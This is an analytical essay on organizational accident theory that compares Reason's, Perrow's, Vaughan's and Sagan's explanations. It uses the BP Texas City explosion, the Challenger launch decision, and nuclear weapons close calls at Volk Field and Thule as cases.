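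Reason's remedy has a related problem. Because chief executives change jobs so often, he wanted a drive for safety that would survive changes of leadership, which he called "CEO-proof". Yet he also thought the drive depended on commitment, competence and an awareness of danger, all of which he assigned to top management. It is hard to see how a company can protect its commitment to safety from the people who supply it. A body with authority over the chief executive, such as a board of directors or a regulator, would have to do so.

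One of Reason's historical cases shows why it matters who sets the goals. From the early 1860s to the late 1880s, the Royal Navy had no major war to fight, and sailors had less to do because steam was replacing sails. Officers kept them busy with polishing, and they filed and rubbed the armoured watertight doors until the doors gleamed but no longer kept water out. Captains needed a sparkling ship to win promotion, and some spent large sums of their own money on paint and polish. Reason presented this as a culture that had adapted to the wrong goal, but the captains were also responding sensibly to the people who controlled their careers. If the navy had promoted officers for accurate gunnery instead, many of them would presumably have found better uses for their crews. The navy had no shareholders, so the case illustrates misplaced rewards rather than the pursuit of profit.

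### A worked illustration

Invented figures can show how a safety decision depends on who makes it. Suppose an upgrade costs $4 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. This reduction of 0.8 percentage points spares society an average of $8 million of harm a year, twice the cost of the upgrade, so society should want it.

Now suppose the firm would bear only 40 per cent of the harm, and neighbours, workers and taxpayers would bear the rest. The upgrade would save the firm an average of $3.2 million a year, less than the $4 million it costs, so a firm that cares only about money would decline it.

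The decision may belong to an executive who receives 1 per cent of the profit. Declining the upgrade adds $4 million to profit in a normal year, and so $40,000 to the executive's pay. If an accident would cost the executive $3 million in total, including lost bonuses and a lost job, the extra risk costs the executive an average of $24,000 a year, so the executive still gains by declining. The executive escapes most of the firm's loss because a bonus can fall to zero after an accident but does not normally go below zero.

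| Who decides | Yearly cost of the upgrade | Average yearly benefit | Choice | What would reverse the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $4 million | $8 million | Upgrade | A cost above $8 million |
| Firm bearing 40 per cent of the harm | $4 million | $3.2 million | Decline | A share of the harm above 50 per cent |
| Executive paid 1 per cent of profit | $40,000 | $24,000 | Decline | A personal loss above $5 million |

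The firm and its executive can also have different interests. If a court or a new law raised the firm's share of the harm to 60 per cent, the upgrade would save the firm $4.8 million and its owners would want it. The executive would still be better off declining it, unless the owners also changed the terms of the job. Making companies pay for accidents, as Perrow wanted in 1981, may therefore achieve little if only the company bears the penalty.

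Everyone in this illustration knows the exact risks, so weak feedback plays no part in the decision and a better reporting system would not change it. Other figures would support Reason's explanation. A firm that bears 80 per cent of the harm would save $6.4 million a year and should buy the upgrade. But if its executives believe that both accident probabilities are a tenth of their true values, they will value the upgrade at only $640,000 and refuse it. Better information would solve that problem. Real executives seldom do such calculations, and most would presumably hate to cause a death regardless of the effect on their pay. The example only shows that two firms can make the same dangerous choice for different reasons and need different remedies.

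### Budget cuts at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit after a maintenance shutdown at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tall distillation tower with flammable liquid. An instrument wrongly showed the level falling, and a separate alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed into a disposal drum and shot out of an open stack. The resulting vapour cloud caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All the dead worked for contractors and were in or near temporary trailers close to the stack.

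The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, published its final report in 2007. The report contains many examples of latent conditions. The operators were probably exhausted after working twelve-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The refinery had cut its central training staff from 28 people to eight. In 2002 BP considered connecting the disposal system to a flare, which would have burned off the escaping vapour, but did not do so. A low rate of personal injuries also reassured managers, although Reason had warned in 1998 that accidents to individuals differ from the rarer accidents that affect whole systems.

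These findings suggest sensible remedies, such as more trainers, shorter stretches of work and a flare. All of them cost money, and the refinery's managers did not control the size of their budget. After BP merged with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, BP's senior executives sought a 25 per cent cut in fixed costs at their refineries. They asked for another 25 per cent cut for 2005, although much of the equipment at Texas City was in poor repair. A plant manager under those instructions could restore the training budget only by taking money from something else.

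The investigators asked who had ordered the cuts, and concluded that cost-cutting, a failure to invest and production pressure from BP's group executives had damaged safety at the refinery. They also found that the company's directors had not properly overseen the prevention of major accidents. Among other things, they recommended that BP appoint a non-executive director with expertise in refinery operations and process safety. Such an appointment changes who takes part in decisions at the top of the company, and no plant manager could have made it.

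Texas City therefore supports the charge against Reason only in part. A search for latent conditions can stop at the training department, whereas asking who ordered the cuts leads to people with more power to prevent the accident. But the investigators used Reason's concept of an organizational accident and still extended their inquiry to BP's directors.

It is less clear why the executives made the cuts. The investigators put the financial losses at more than $1.5 billion. If BP bore most of that, its shareholders would have been better off paying for the repairs, unlike the owners of the firm in the illustration. The executives may have misjudged the danger because the injury figures looked good, as Reason would expect. Or they may have had more to gain personally from savings than to lose from an accident. The refinery's bonus scheme fits both explanations, because it gave costs much more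 weight than safety and measured safety by the injury rate. To choose between the explanations, one would need to know what the senior executives had heard about the refinery's condition and how the company paid them.

### How far back to look

Reason could fairly reply that he had never confined blame to the plant. He had traced latent failures to senior executives and regulators since 1990, and in *Engineering a Safety Culture* he argued that most of the effective solutions lay with technical managers and regulators. He later came to think that investigators were going too far in tracing accidents to causes remote from the plant. Like Perrow, he objected to blaming an accident on conditions that are just as common where no accident happens. Commercial pressure is one such condition, and the people who run a plant can seldom do anything about it. He concluded that causes of this kind are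 too general to explain a particular accident or help anyone prevent it.

This point has some merit. BP's cost targets also applied to its other refineries, which did not explode that day. Explaining why Texas City did requires local facts, such as the faulty instrument, the open stack and the trailers.

Reason's point about control is less convincing. No company can abolish competition, but identifiable people decided to cut the budget by 25 per cent, and they could have decided otherwise. The cut was a remote cause for the refinery's staff, but not for the executives in charge of the budget.

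A cause can also be responsible for most accidents without helping to predict which plant will have one. If 100 plants each have a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of a disaster, as in the earlier illustration, and budget cuts raise this to 1 per cent everywhere, the group will go from an average of one disaster every five years to one every year. In a typical year, 99 of the plants will have the cuts but no disaster, so an investigator at the hundredth could truthfully report that the cuts do not distinguish it from the rest, even though reversing them would prevent four disasters in five. Studies comparing many firms would be needed to show whether real cost pressure raises the risk by anything like this much.

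## Culture or power in the Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Investigators had better evidence than usual of what the people in charge knew beforehand. Engineers had told managers the evening before that it would be too cold to launch, and many of the people involved later described the argument under oath. Perrow and Vaughan still disagreed about what the evidence showed. Vaughan thought managers and engineers had slowly come to share a mistaken idea of what was safe, while Perrow thought managers had used their power to overrule engineers who were right.

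### The night before the launch

Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each booster came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. If the first ring failed, the second was supposed to hold. For years, NASA had been finding damaged O-rings after flights.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the evening from testimony. On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol engineer Robert Ebeling heard how cold the night would be and called his colleagues together. Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch, but no earlier flight had launched with O-rings colder than 53°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site in Florida, asked Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to recommend a launch temperature. McDonald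 said this should be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

Two telephone conferences followed. In the first, at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, Judson Lovingood of Marshall understood Thiokol to be advising a delay. He thought Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme from Houston, should be told. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and decided not to tell Aldrich.

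In the second conference, which began at about 8:45, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly explained that cold would harden the rings and slow their movement into place in the first fraction of a second after ignition. It would be like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the 53°F flight a year earlier, jet-black soot had got past the first ring in both boosters. Somebody pointed out that soot had also got past on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had much more, but he could not quantify the danger. He said he had been trying since October to get data on how well the rings spring back.

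Lund then advised against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, argued that Thiokol's data did not change the existing case for flying. Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's booster manager, asked for five minutes to talk privately.

The private discussion lasted about half an hour. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, said a management decision was necessary. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly recalled Mason quietly asking whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. Mason then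 told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager made the decision without the engineers, and Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now supported launching.

Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that a booster was ready to fly. But that evening, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and nobody could prove that the motor would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, noted that most of the seals held the next day, so an engineer who had proved that they would all fail would have been wrong.

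The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that NASA managers Mulloy and Hardy did not believe they had pressured Thiokol. In the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, NASA officials said they had rejected the first recommendation because the engineers' data "didn't hold together". Mason said Marshall's comments had made little difference to him.

### Why Vaughan gave up on misconduct

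The Commission described a conflict between engineering data and management judgments. NASA was short of money and under pressure to launch often, Mulloy had waived a launch restriction six times in a row, and the officials with the final say never heard about the engineers' objection. It looked to many people as though managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives.

Vaughan thought so too at first. She was writing a book about organizational misconduct and wanted a case that did not involve a for-profit company. Her working theory was that competition and scarce resources push organizations to break rules, and that regulators fail to deter them. NASA's managers looked like *amoral calculators*, a term from the study of regulation for people who break safety rules whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty.

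Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes how the archives changed her mind. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined three of the most controversial apparent rule violations and found that the managers had followed NASA's rules. For example, members of the Commission had assumed that "waiving" a launch constraint meant ignoring it. At NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review before a flight, and a waiver was the signed record that engineers had done the review and found grounds for an exception. Feynman was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" in the booster documents. Vaughan found the same words in documents for other parts of the shuttle, because NASA required engineers to judge the risk that remained after they had done everything they could.

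Vaughan then followed the booster decisions from 1977 onwards. When O-rings came back from a flight damaged, engineers treated the damage as a possible danger, analysed it, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. If the next flight succeeded, the decision became a precedent, and over the years the engineers accepted more and more damage. She called this the *normalization of deviance*, in which a group gradually comes to accept warning signs as normal. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had themselves prepared the risk assessments behind these decisions.

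The shuttle's 24 flights without a loss were weak evidence of safety, as are a plant's years without an accident. If each flight had carried a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, NASA would still have had a 79 per cent chance of losing no shuttle in 24 flights.

Vaughan gave two reasons why nobody stopped this process. One was a "culture of production". The White House and Congress had cut NASA's budgets and made efficiency the measure of success, so compromises between cost, schedule and safety came to seem normal to everyone. The other was "structural secrecy", meaning that an organization's structure can hide how serious a problem is even if nobody intends it to. Before each launch, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts, but their analysis had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time it reached the top review. She concluded that the disaster came from conformity, and that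 the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct.

Vaughan's evidence is very strong on the years before the launch but harder to interpret for the night itself. She points out that 15 working engineers took part in the teleconference, but that the Commission called only the seven who had opposed launching. Boisjoly, however, testified that nobody in the room in Utah had spoken in favour of launching, though he acknowledged that some colleagues had since said they would support the decision. Those colleagues may have agreed all along, or may have found it easier to agree once their managers had decided.

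### Perrow and Allinson object

In the 1999 afterword to *Normal Accidents*, Perrow complained that Vaughan's interpretation left out the "extraordinary display of power" that overcame the engineers' objections. "We miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power," he wrote. He said she had ignored reports of waste and corruption at NASA and played down accounts critical of the managers, including those by Boisjoly and McDonald. He also thought her own evidence counted against her interpretation, because people who had since left the organization described the night of the launch decision quite differently from those who had stayed.

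Perrow's case is strongest on the private discussion at Thiokol. About ten engineers were in the room, but the four managers made the decision, and Mason asked the manager who represented engineering to stop thinking like an engineer. A shared belief that the O-rings were safe enough cannot explain this disagreement, because some of the people who knew the rings best no longer shared it. In *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly later called the managers' discussion an "unethical decision-making forum".

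How much power NASA used over Thiokol is less clear. McDonald told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that Thiokol "was directed to reassess" the data because NASA did not consider its recommendation acceptable. But Hardy had said he would not launch without the company's agreement, so Thiokol could apparently have stopped the launch by repeating its advice. However, NASA was also Thiokol's customer, and customers can often influence a contractor without giving an order.

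Perrow admitted that the engineers had "fumbled the ball" by failing to arrange their data so that the effect of temperature was hard to dispute. This slightly weakens his case, because if a better chart might have changed the managers' minds, their power does not fully explain the outcome.

The philosopher Robert Allinson (1998) was angrier. In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, he accused Vaughan of turning the participants into parts of a machine, so that nobody was responsible for what they did. He quoted her claims that culture had "scripted in advance" how people behaved that night, and that they were unlikely to have decided otherwise. He argued that anyone who wants to put lives at risk has to show that it is safe to do so, and that it was wrong to ask Thiokol's engineers to prove that a launch was certain to fail, which they could never have done. He also objected that nobody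 had told the crew about the O-rings. Vaughan had argued that the middle managers broke no rule by keeping the dispute to themselves, but Allinson replied that some emergencies require people to break rules.

Allinson sometimes treats an explanation as if it were an excuse. Vaughan can explain why a manager found a risk acceptable, and we can still conclude that the manager should have stopped the launch. Allinson has a better argument against the idea that the decision was more or less inevitable. Some of Vaughan's own findings support him, because they show that people in this culture sometimes refused to launch. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had previously caused a two-month delay to another launch, and NASA had already postponed *Challenger* three times.

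### Power in what people take for granted

Vaughan's work offers a good answer to Perrow, that power also works through what people come to take for granted. She borrows the phrase "servants of power" from an earlier study of engineers. Corporations and government pay for much of engineers' training, where they learn to care about cost, accept authority and meet production goals. By the time engineers enter a meeting, they may already believe that managers have the right to overrule them.

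Some of the testimony fits this view closely. Boisjoly fought the launch harder than almost anyone, yet he told the Commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer's view and then decide. Another engineer told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but added, "I'm not of that grade structure". If power works this way, studying culture need not mean leaving power out. Boisjoly still disliked Vaughan's account, and told her "You make us sound like puppets" when she sent him her manuscript.

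Vaughan ended her 1996 book on *Challenger* by warning that NASA was under the same economic strain again. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke apart as it returned to Earth, after a piece of insulating foam had struck it. Foam had come loose on earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept it, much as it had accepted damage to the O-rings. In *System Effects*, Vaughan notes that the managers responsible for the *Challenger* decision had been transferred or had retired early, yet their successors repeated the pattern. She concludes that replacing individuals does little good if the pressures of their jobs stay the same.

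The *Columbia* accident is strong evidence against blaming a few bad managers, but weaker evidence against Perrow's view. He thought power came with control of an organization, and NASA's new managers had much the same control as the old ones. NASA's safety offices, for instance, still got their money from the activities they were supposed to check. The investigation was also not an independent test of Vaughan's theory, because she worked on its staff and the investigators compared their evidence with her findings on *Challenger*.

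By this time Vaughan was also writing about power more directly, and she made two criticisms of the *Challenger* Commission that Perrow could have agreed with. She said it had left out managers' power over engineers, which she believed had stifled the engineers' input in crucial decisions. She also thought it had blamed NASA's leaders for cuts that the White House and Congress had forced on them.

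### How to tell the two explanations apart

The two explanations still lead to different expectations. If shared beliefs decided the matter, managers would have asked for equally strong evidence for launching and for waiting, and most of the engineers who kept quiet would have privately thought the launch was safe. If power decided it, managers would have accepted weak arguments for launching and demanded much stronger ones for waiting, especially when a delay would be costly.

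Lund's and Boisjoly's statements about the burden of proof support the power explanation. Mason's reasoning also supports it to some extent. He was reassured by tests in which O-rings had sealed with large pieces cut out of them, although Boisjoly's main worry was that cold rings would move too slowly. But Mason may have sincerely believed that the tests showed a wide margin of safety, as Vaughan would expect after years of O-ring damage being treated as acceptable.

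The events of one night are not enough to decide between culture and power. A better test would compare many launches to which engineers objected, recording how good their data were, how much a delay would have cost and whether managers gave way. The earlier two-month delay is one such case, and it supports Vaughan's explanation because the engineers got their way even though the delay was long. Notes that the silent engineers made before the accident would also help, because knowing how the flight ended may have affected their later recollections.

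The testimony described here does not show what Thiokol's managers thought NASA might do if they refused to change their advice, which would be the most useful evidence about them. There is more evidence about how the company treated dissent afterwards. The Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs* quotes William Rogers, the Commission's chairman, telling Kilminster that the engineers should be "promoted, not demoted or pushed aside". But by then the engineers' objections were public and embarrassing, so their treatment is a poor guide to what they risked by objecting the night before the launch.

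### Safety culture as an explanation

Perrow's complaint also applies to *safety culture*, an organization's shared attitudes and practices concerning safety, which has become a popular explanation for accidents in many industries. Susan Silbey, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found in *Taming Prometheus* (2009) that references to safety culture in popular and academic writing rose more than fourfold between 2000 and 2007. She distinguished three ideas of culture in this literature.

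Some writers treat culture as an attitude that causes people to behave safely or carelessly. Others treat it as a feature of the organization that managers can engineer. A third group sees it as emerging from everything people do together, and thinks nobody can fully predict or control it. Silbey preferred the third view because it allows for groups with different interests and unequal power. That view is also the least useful to managers, since it offers no reliable way to produce a safer culture.

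Silbey mainly objected that the first two ideas tend to shift responsibility onto the people with the least authority. Researchers often measure a safety culture by the attitudes and behaviour of individuals, who are frequently at the bottom of the hierarchy. She linked this to a larger political change. From the late nineteenth century, insurance, workers' compensation and regulation had spread the costs of industrial accidents across firms and society, which made it less important to find an individual to blame. She argued that talk of safety culture emerged as advocates of free markets were dismantling that system.

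The fourfold rise shows that the term became fashionable, but not why, or whether the fashion harmed workers. Silbey wrote that talk of culture "often" focuses on low-level workers but need not. Reason, for example, assigned the commitment to safety to top management, and the *Columbia* investigators criticized NASA's culture while also tracing the accident to political and budgetary decisions made outside the agency. Silbey's warning is most useful as a check on particular studies, because a company that surveys its technicians' attitudes but never examines its directors' decisions will probably conclude that the technicians are the problem.

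Dekker and Nyce (2013), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, discuss Feldman's research, which traced the shuttle accidents to faults in the whole organization, including its habit of trusting numbers and discounting other evidence. Feldman then recommended that engineers take more responsibility, and that those who violated a duty to prevent harm face penalties, up to the loss of their licences. This advice fits *Challenger* poorly, because Boisjoly, Thompson and McDonald did speak up, and a threat to their licences would hardly have given them more influence over Mason.

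Sidney Dekker and James Nyce argue that safety research has mostly ignored power or treated it as something one person has and can hand to another. Hospitals and airlines, for example, train junior staff to question their superiors. But a trainee surgeon who has learned to challenge a senior colleague still needs that colleague's letter of recommendation. Dekker and Nyce would rather study power as a process present in all of an organization's work, including its safety procedures.

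### Three forms of power at the launch

Dekker and Nyce quote the safety researcher Stian Antonsen, who wrote in 2009 that studies of safety "rarely" address power and so make organizations look more harmonious than they are. Antonsen drew on the political theorist Steven Lukes, who distinguished three forms of power: winning an open disagreement, keeping an issue off the agenda, and shaping what others want so that no disagreement arises.

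The first form of power is easy to find at Thiokol, where the managers and the engineers openly disagreed and the managers won. Perrow had this kind of power in mind, and explaining it does not require a theory of culture.

The second form had operated for much longer. The O-ring problem did not appear in the readiness documents for the flight, and the senior officials Jesse Moore and Aldrich did not know that Mulloy had repeatedly waived a launch constraint imposed because of it. On the evening before the launch, Reinartz kept the engineers' objection from Aldrich, although Lovingood had suggested telling him. That was one person's decision, whereas many of the earlier omissions could have come from the ordinary condensing of reports that Vaughan described.

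Money also influenced which problems got attention. A booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far less time each day on the O-rings than on the parachutes that brought the used boosters down. If a parachute failed, an expensive booster sank. Eroded O-rings, he said, "didn't have serious economic consequences". The budget made the parachutes more urgent, so the O-ring problem could receive less attention without anyone suppressing it.

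The third form is close to Vaughan's account of engineers who had learned to accept deadlines and their managers' authority. It is also the hardest to test, because a critic can see power at work when the engineers object and lose, and also when they agree, by saying that power has shaped their wishes. To make the claim testable, the critic has to show who shaped those wishes and what the engineers would otherwise have wanted.

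Allinson quotes Vaughan's finding that NASA tested equipment extensively early in the Apollo programme but cut spending on safety testing for the shuttle. Engineers presumably had similar training in both periods, so their profession alone is unlikely to explain the change. The budgets set by the White House and Congress are a more plausible cause. The comparison is imperfect, since a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, but it suggests that what NASA's engineers regarded as normal depended partly on how much money politicians gave them.

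## Conflicting interests inside hazardous organizations

Thiokol's managers and engineers worked for the same company, but they had different things to lose if the shuttle stayed on the ground. Scott Sagan, the political scientist whose work influenced Perrow's 1999 afterword, thinks such differences are normal in organizations that run dangerous technology. In *The Limits of Safety* (1995, first published in 1993), Sagan used declassified archives to uncover close calls with American nuclear weapons. His article "Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability" followed in 1994.

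The theory assumes that an organization's leaders and units have different goals, and that safety is only one of them. A general may want bombers that can take off within minutes, while a squadron commander wants a clean inspection record. Neither wants an accident, but they may disagree about how much to give up to avoid one. Nuclear weapons are a hard test for this theory because the armed forces have money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful. If conflicting interests make even these weapons less safe, they probably reduce safety at least as much in a chemical plant.

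### The claims of high reliability theory

Sagan argued mainly against *high reliability theory*, the view that some organizations run hazardous technology almost without accidents through redundancy, training, culture and learning. The research behind it began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Karlene Roberts recalls that she and her colleagues were worried about a growing number of catastrophes that seemed to result from how organizations worked.

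Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, describes how the group did its research. Todd La Porte, a political scientist and former Marine attack pilot, led the group, which included Gene Rochlin, a physicist by training. They noticed that some hazardous organizations were doing far better than Perrow's theory suggested, and chose several to study: the air traffic control system, the electricity operations of a Californian utility and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. They later added the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Over three years, three senior researchers went to sea for five to ten days at a time. One might watch the flight deck while another observed the bridge and a third learned how the tower launched and recovered aircraft.

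*High reliability organizations*, a blog post on this research, quotes Sagan's summary of the group's main assumption, that well-designed organizations could "compensate for well-known human frailties". The post also lists the remedies Sagan drew from the group's work: leaders give safety a high priority and say so consistently; several independent channels do the same job, in case one fails; people close to a danger have the authority to respond to it; and the organization recruits and trains people to care about reliability, and learns from accidents, near misses and simulations.

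Redundancy shows why these remedies are attractive. If each of two checks misses one fault in 100, and the checks fail independently, both will miss only one fault in 10,000. An organization could apparently become very safe even if none of its members is especially careful.

### How conflicting interests weaken the remedies

Leaders who put safety first usually have to give up something else they want. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the Berkeley group studied organizations in which this conflict was unusually mild. An aircraft carrier in peacetime mainly trains its crew, so it can delay flights in bad weather without serious consequences. In wartime, speed may matter more than the safety of the aircraft or even the ship. Before the *Columbia* accident, NASA managers were still saying that safety came first, but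 the agency gave all shuttle employees a screensaver counting down to a construction milestone for the space station.

Dulac and colleagues also count air traffic control among the organizations whose main purpose is safety. Perrow's example of controllers who judged themselves by their use of landing slots suggests that goals can conflict even there. Commanders of nuclear forces have a particularly difficult conflict, because they want a weapon to work whenever the president orders its use and never without such an order. An extra lock helps prevent use without an order but may get in the way when the president gives one.

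Redundancy has technical limits as well as political ones. *Limits of safety*, the abstract of a conference paper by Sagan, warns that extra safety devices often produce hidden common-mode failures, in which a single cause disables several devices. If one fault in 1,000 gets past both checks described above for the same reason, together they will miss about 11 faults in 10,000 instead of one.

Backups can also cause failures. *Normal Accidents* describes how the American headquarters for missile warning continually sent its command posts a message to confirm the line was working. The message had the same format as a real warning, with the number of missiles set at zero. A faulty 46-cent chip changed the zero to a two, and bomber crews started their engines. Interests add to the danger when people treat extra protection as permission to take more risk. For example, a commander who trusts the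 backups may feel able to keep more weapons on alert.

Giving authority to people close to the danger helps only if they use it for safety. A unit whose superiors judge it by output will probably use its freedom to raise output. As Sagan recognized, strong military training can also make people so loyal to their unit that they conceal its mistakes.

Sagan's political argument applies most directly to learning. According to his abstract, the "parochial interests" of an organization's members limit what it learns from accidents and near accidents. A pilot who reports a mistake may be telling the officer who decides on promotions. Suppose a force has 200 near misses a year and crews report half of them. A new commander then starts punishing mistakes. Near misses rise to 300, but crews report only a fifth of them. Headquarters sees reports fall from 100 to 60 and may conclude that the commander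 has made the force safer.

An inquiry can distort the lessons of an accident even when everybody knows it happened. If the organization investigates itself, blaming a junior operator is easier than questioning a mission its leaders value. The crews then get more training and the mission continues. Organizations also keep information from outsiders who might draw less convenient conclusions. When Perrow asked chemical companies and trade associations for help with his research, they generally told him they did not want to wash their dirty linen in public.

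The history of weapon design offers some of the best evidence for Sagan's theory. Until the mid-1970s, American nuclear weapons were not fully protected against exploding accidentally in a fire or plane crash. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories had worked intensively on the problem between 1968 and 1972, but older weapons that fell short of the new standards stayed on quick-reaction alert until 1990. The engineer Bob Peurifoy and several colleagues spent about two decades pressing for changes against bureaucratic and military resistance. Better reporting would have done little to shorten the delay, because people in the system already knew about the danger. The resistance came from understandable concerns about budgets and readiness, not from doubts about the engineering, since replacing the weapons would have cost money and taken some off alert for a time.

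### Volk Field, 1962

Sagan's best-known discovery comes from the Cuban missile crisis. Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021) retells it, drawing on an interview with him. To prepare for war, the US Air Force had scattered 161 F-106 interceptors across the northern United States. These aircraft could fire nuclear missiles with 1.5-kiloton warheads at Soviet bombers. Each aircraft had a crew of one, so according to Sagan only the pilot's determination and training prevented the weapon from being used.

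Around midnight on 25 October 1962, a guard at the air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a bear climbing the fence and mistook it for an intruder. The guard shot at it and raised the alarm, which warned other bases about possible saboteurs. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake set off the wrong alarm, a klaxon that meant a Soviet attack had begun. Pilots started their engines. A commander telephoned Duluth, learned that there was no attack, and drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop the aircraft.

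Much of this fits Perrow's original theory better than Sagan's political one. Nobody had foreseen that a guard's alarm in one state would lead pilots in another to prepare nuclear-armed aircraft for take-off. The wiring mistake served no one's interests, and Racket's account mentions nobody hiding a hazard or overruling an objection. But the Air Force's desire for readiness made the mistake much more dangerous. Dan Barry, a pilot who waited on the tarmac that night, later recalled that his unit had never flown with a nuclear weapon on board. Leaders had spread the interceptors out to be ready for an attack, and so accepted a greater risk of using the weapons by mistake.

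High reliability theorists could also point to the telephone call. The commander checked the alarm through a second channel and acted on his own initiative, and both remedies worked. Sagan says that reaching all-out nuclear war would have taken many more steps. How close the pilots came to taking off still matters, because a few minutes' difference could have made the call useless.

Sagan found the incident through declassified documents and Freedom of Information Act requests. Secrecy had therefore kept outsiders from learning about it for decades. The secrecy may have protected the Air Force's reputation, but armed forces also have to keep their alert procedures from an enemy, and the secrecy alone does not show which motive mattered more.

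### Thule, 1968

In the 1960s the US Air Force kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack on their bases could not destroy them all. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* reports numerous accidents involving these and other armed aircraft, in which planes crashed and crews dropped bombs by mistake. In 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, and contaminated the area.

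PS Audio's *command and control*, a magazine article about Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, reports that the bomber had been circling over an early-warning station. The station watched for Soviet missiles heading for America. If headquarters lost contact with the station, the bomber's crew could look down and report whether it was still there.

The arrangement also created a new danger. If the bomber had crashed into the station, headquarters would have lost both the radar and the bomber crew who could explain its silence. Headquarters could have mistaken this for a Soviet attack, especially if the crash had caused a nuclear explosion. Officers would have had other sources of information, so war was far from certain. But the bomber and the station were not independent safeguards, because one crash could have destroyed both.

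The United States ended its airborne alert the day after the crash, though earlier accidents had not led it to do so. The speed of the decision suggests that its leaders could have stopped keeping armed bombers in the air sooner, but had thought readiness worth the risk. This supports Sagan's premise about competing priorities. The decision also shows that organizations can learn from accidents, although two circumstances made this lesson easier to accept. By 1968 the country had many missiles that could survive a first strike, so it needed the bombers less. The crash also happened on the territory of an ally, Denmark, which gave people outside the Air Force a strong interest in how the Air Force responded.

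### The absence of an accidental detonation

*Sagan (The origins of accidents)*, a set of lecture slides, gives three reasons from Sagan's first chapter for taking the risk of accidental nuclear war seriously, even though no nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident. First, things that have never happened before happen all the time in history. Second, only a few countries had owned nuclear weapons, and for only about fifty years. Third, anyone who estimates the risk should examine near catastrophes as well as actual ones.

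The third reason is the most useful, but near catastrophes can support either side. Suppose there were ten close calls, each with the same chance of ending in an explosion. If that chance was one in two, all ten would end harmlessly only about once in a thousand times, so the record would be strong evidence that the safeguards worked better than that. If the chance was one in twenty, all ten would end harmlessly about 60 per cent of the time. The record therefore rules out nearly worthless safeguards, but it is consistent with a risk that most people would find unacceptable for a nuclear explosion.

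*Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* gives safeguards some credit because at least some of them worked in the accidents that came closest to an explosion. This doesn't refute Sagan, who argued that safety has limits, not that every safeguard fails. But because there has been no accidental detonation, it is hard to say how much conflicting interests have raised the risk. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is small can accept most of Sagan's history and still trust the organizations he describes.

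Sagan argued in *On the Brink*, a later review of Schlosser's book, that no reasonable goal for the American arsenal required more than a thousand weapons on a hair trigger. This is close to Perrow's advice to scale back or redesign dangerous systems. Following that advice would reduce the harm that conflicting interests can do, even if the conflicts were never resolved.

### What Perrow took from Sagan

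In the afterword, Perrow credited Sagan with making two ideas explicit tools of analysis. The first was limited rationality, meaning that people can understand and attend to only so much at once. It underlies the "garbage can" model, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen developed and Clarke applied to the contaminated building in Binghamton. Perrow thought confusion and wrong lessons from experience were especially likely in risky systems because so much about them is uncertain.

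The second idea was the power theory of organizations, which treats an organization as a tool of the people who control it. This is hard to combine with the first idea, since a confused organization makes a poor tool. Perrow reconciled the two by describing interest groups, inside and outside the organization, that all try to use it for their own purposes. Confusion may even help the stronger groups. When the cause of an accident is unclear, several explanations are defensible, and the people in charge of the inquiry can choose one that suits them.

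Perrow particularly admired Sagan for making the role of group interests "a researchable question rather than an assumption". To study it, a researcher has to say which group wanted what and how this affected safety, and look for evidence that could prove the claim wrong. The success of NASA's scheme for reporting near accidents in aviation fits Sagan's view that fear of blame discourages reporting, but it also shows that a remedy from high reliability theory can work once somebody has dealt with the conflict of interest.

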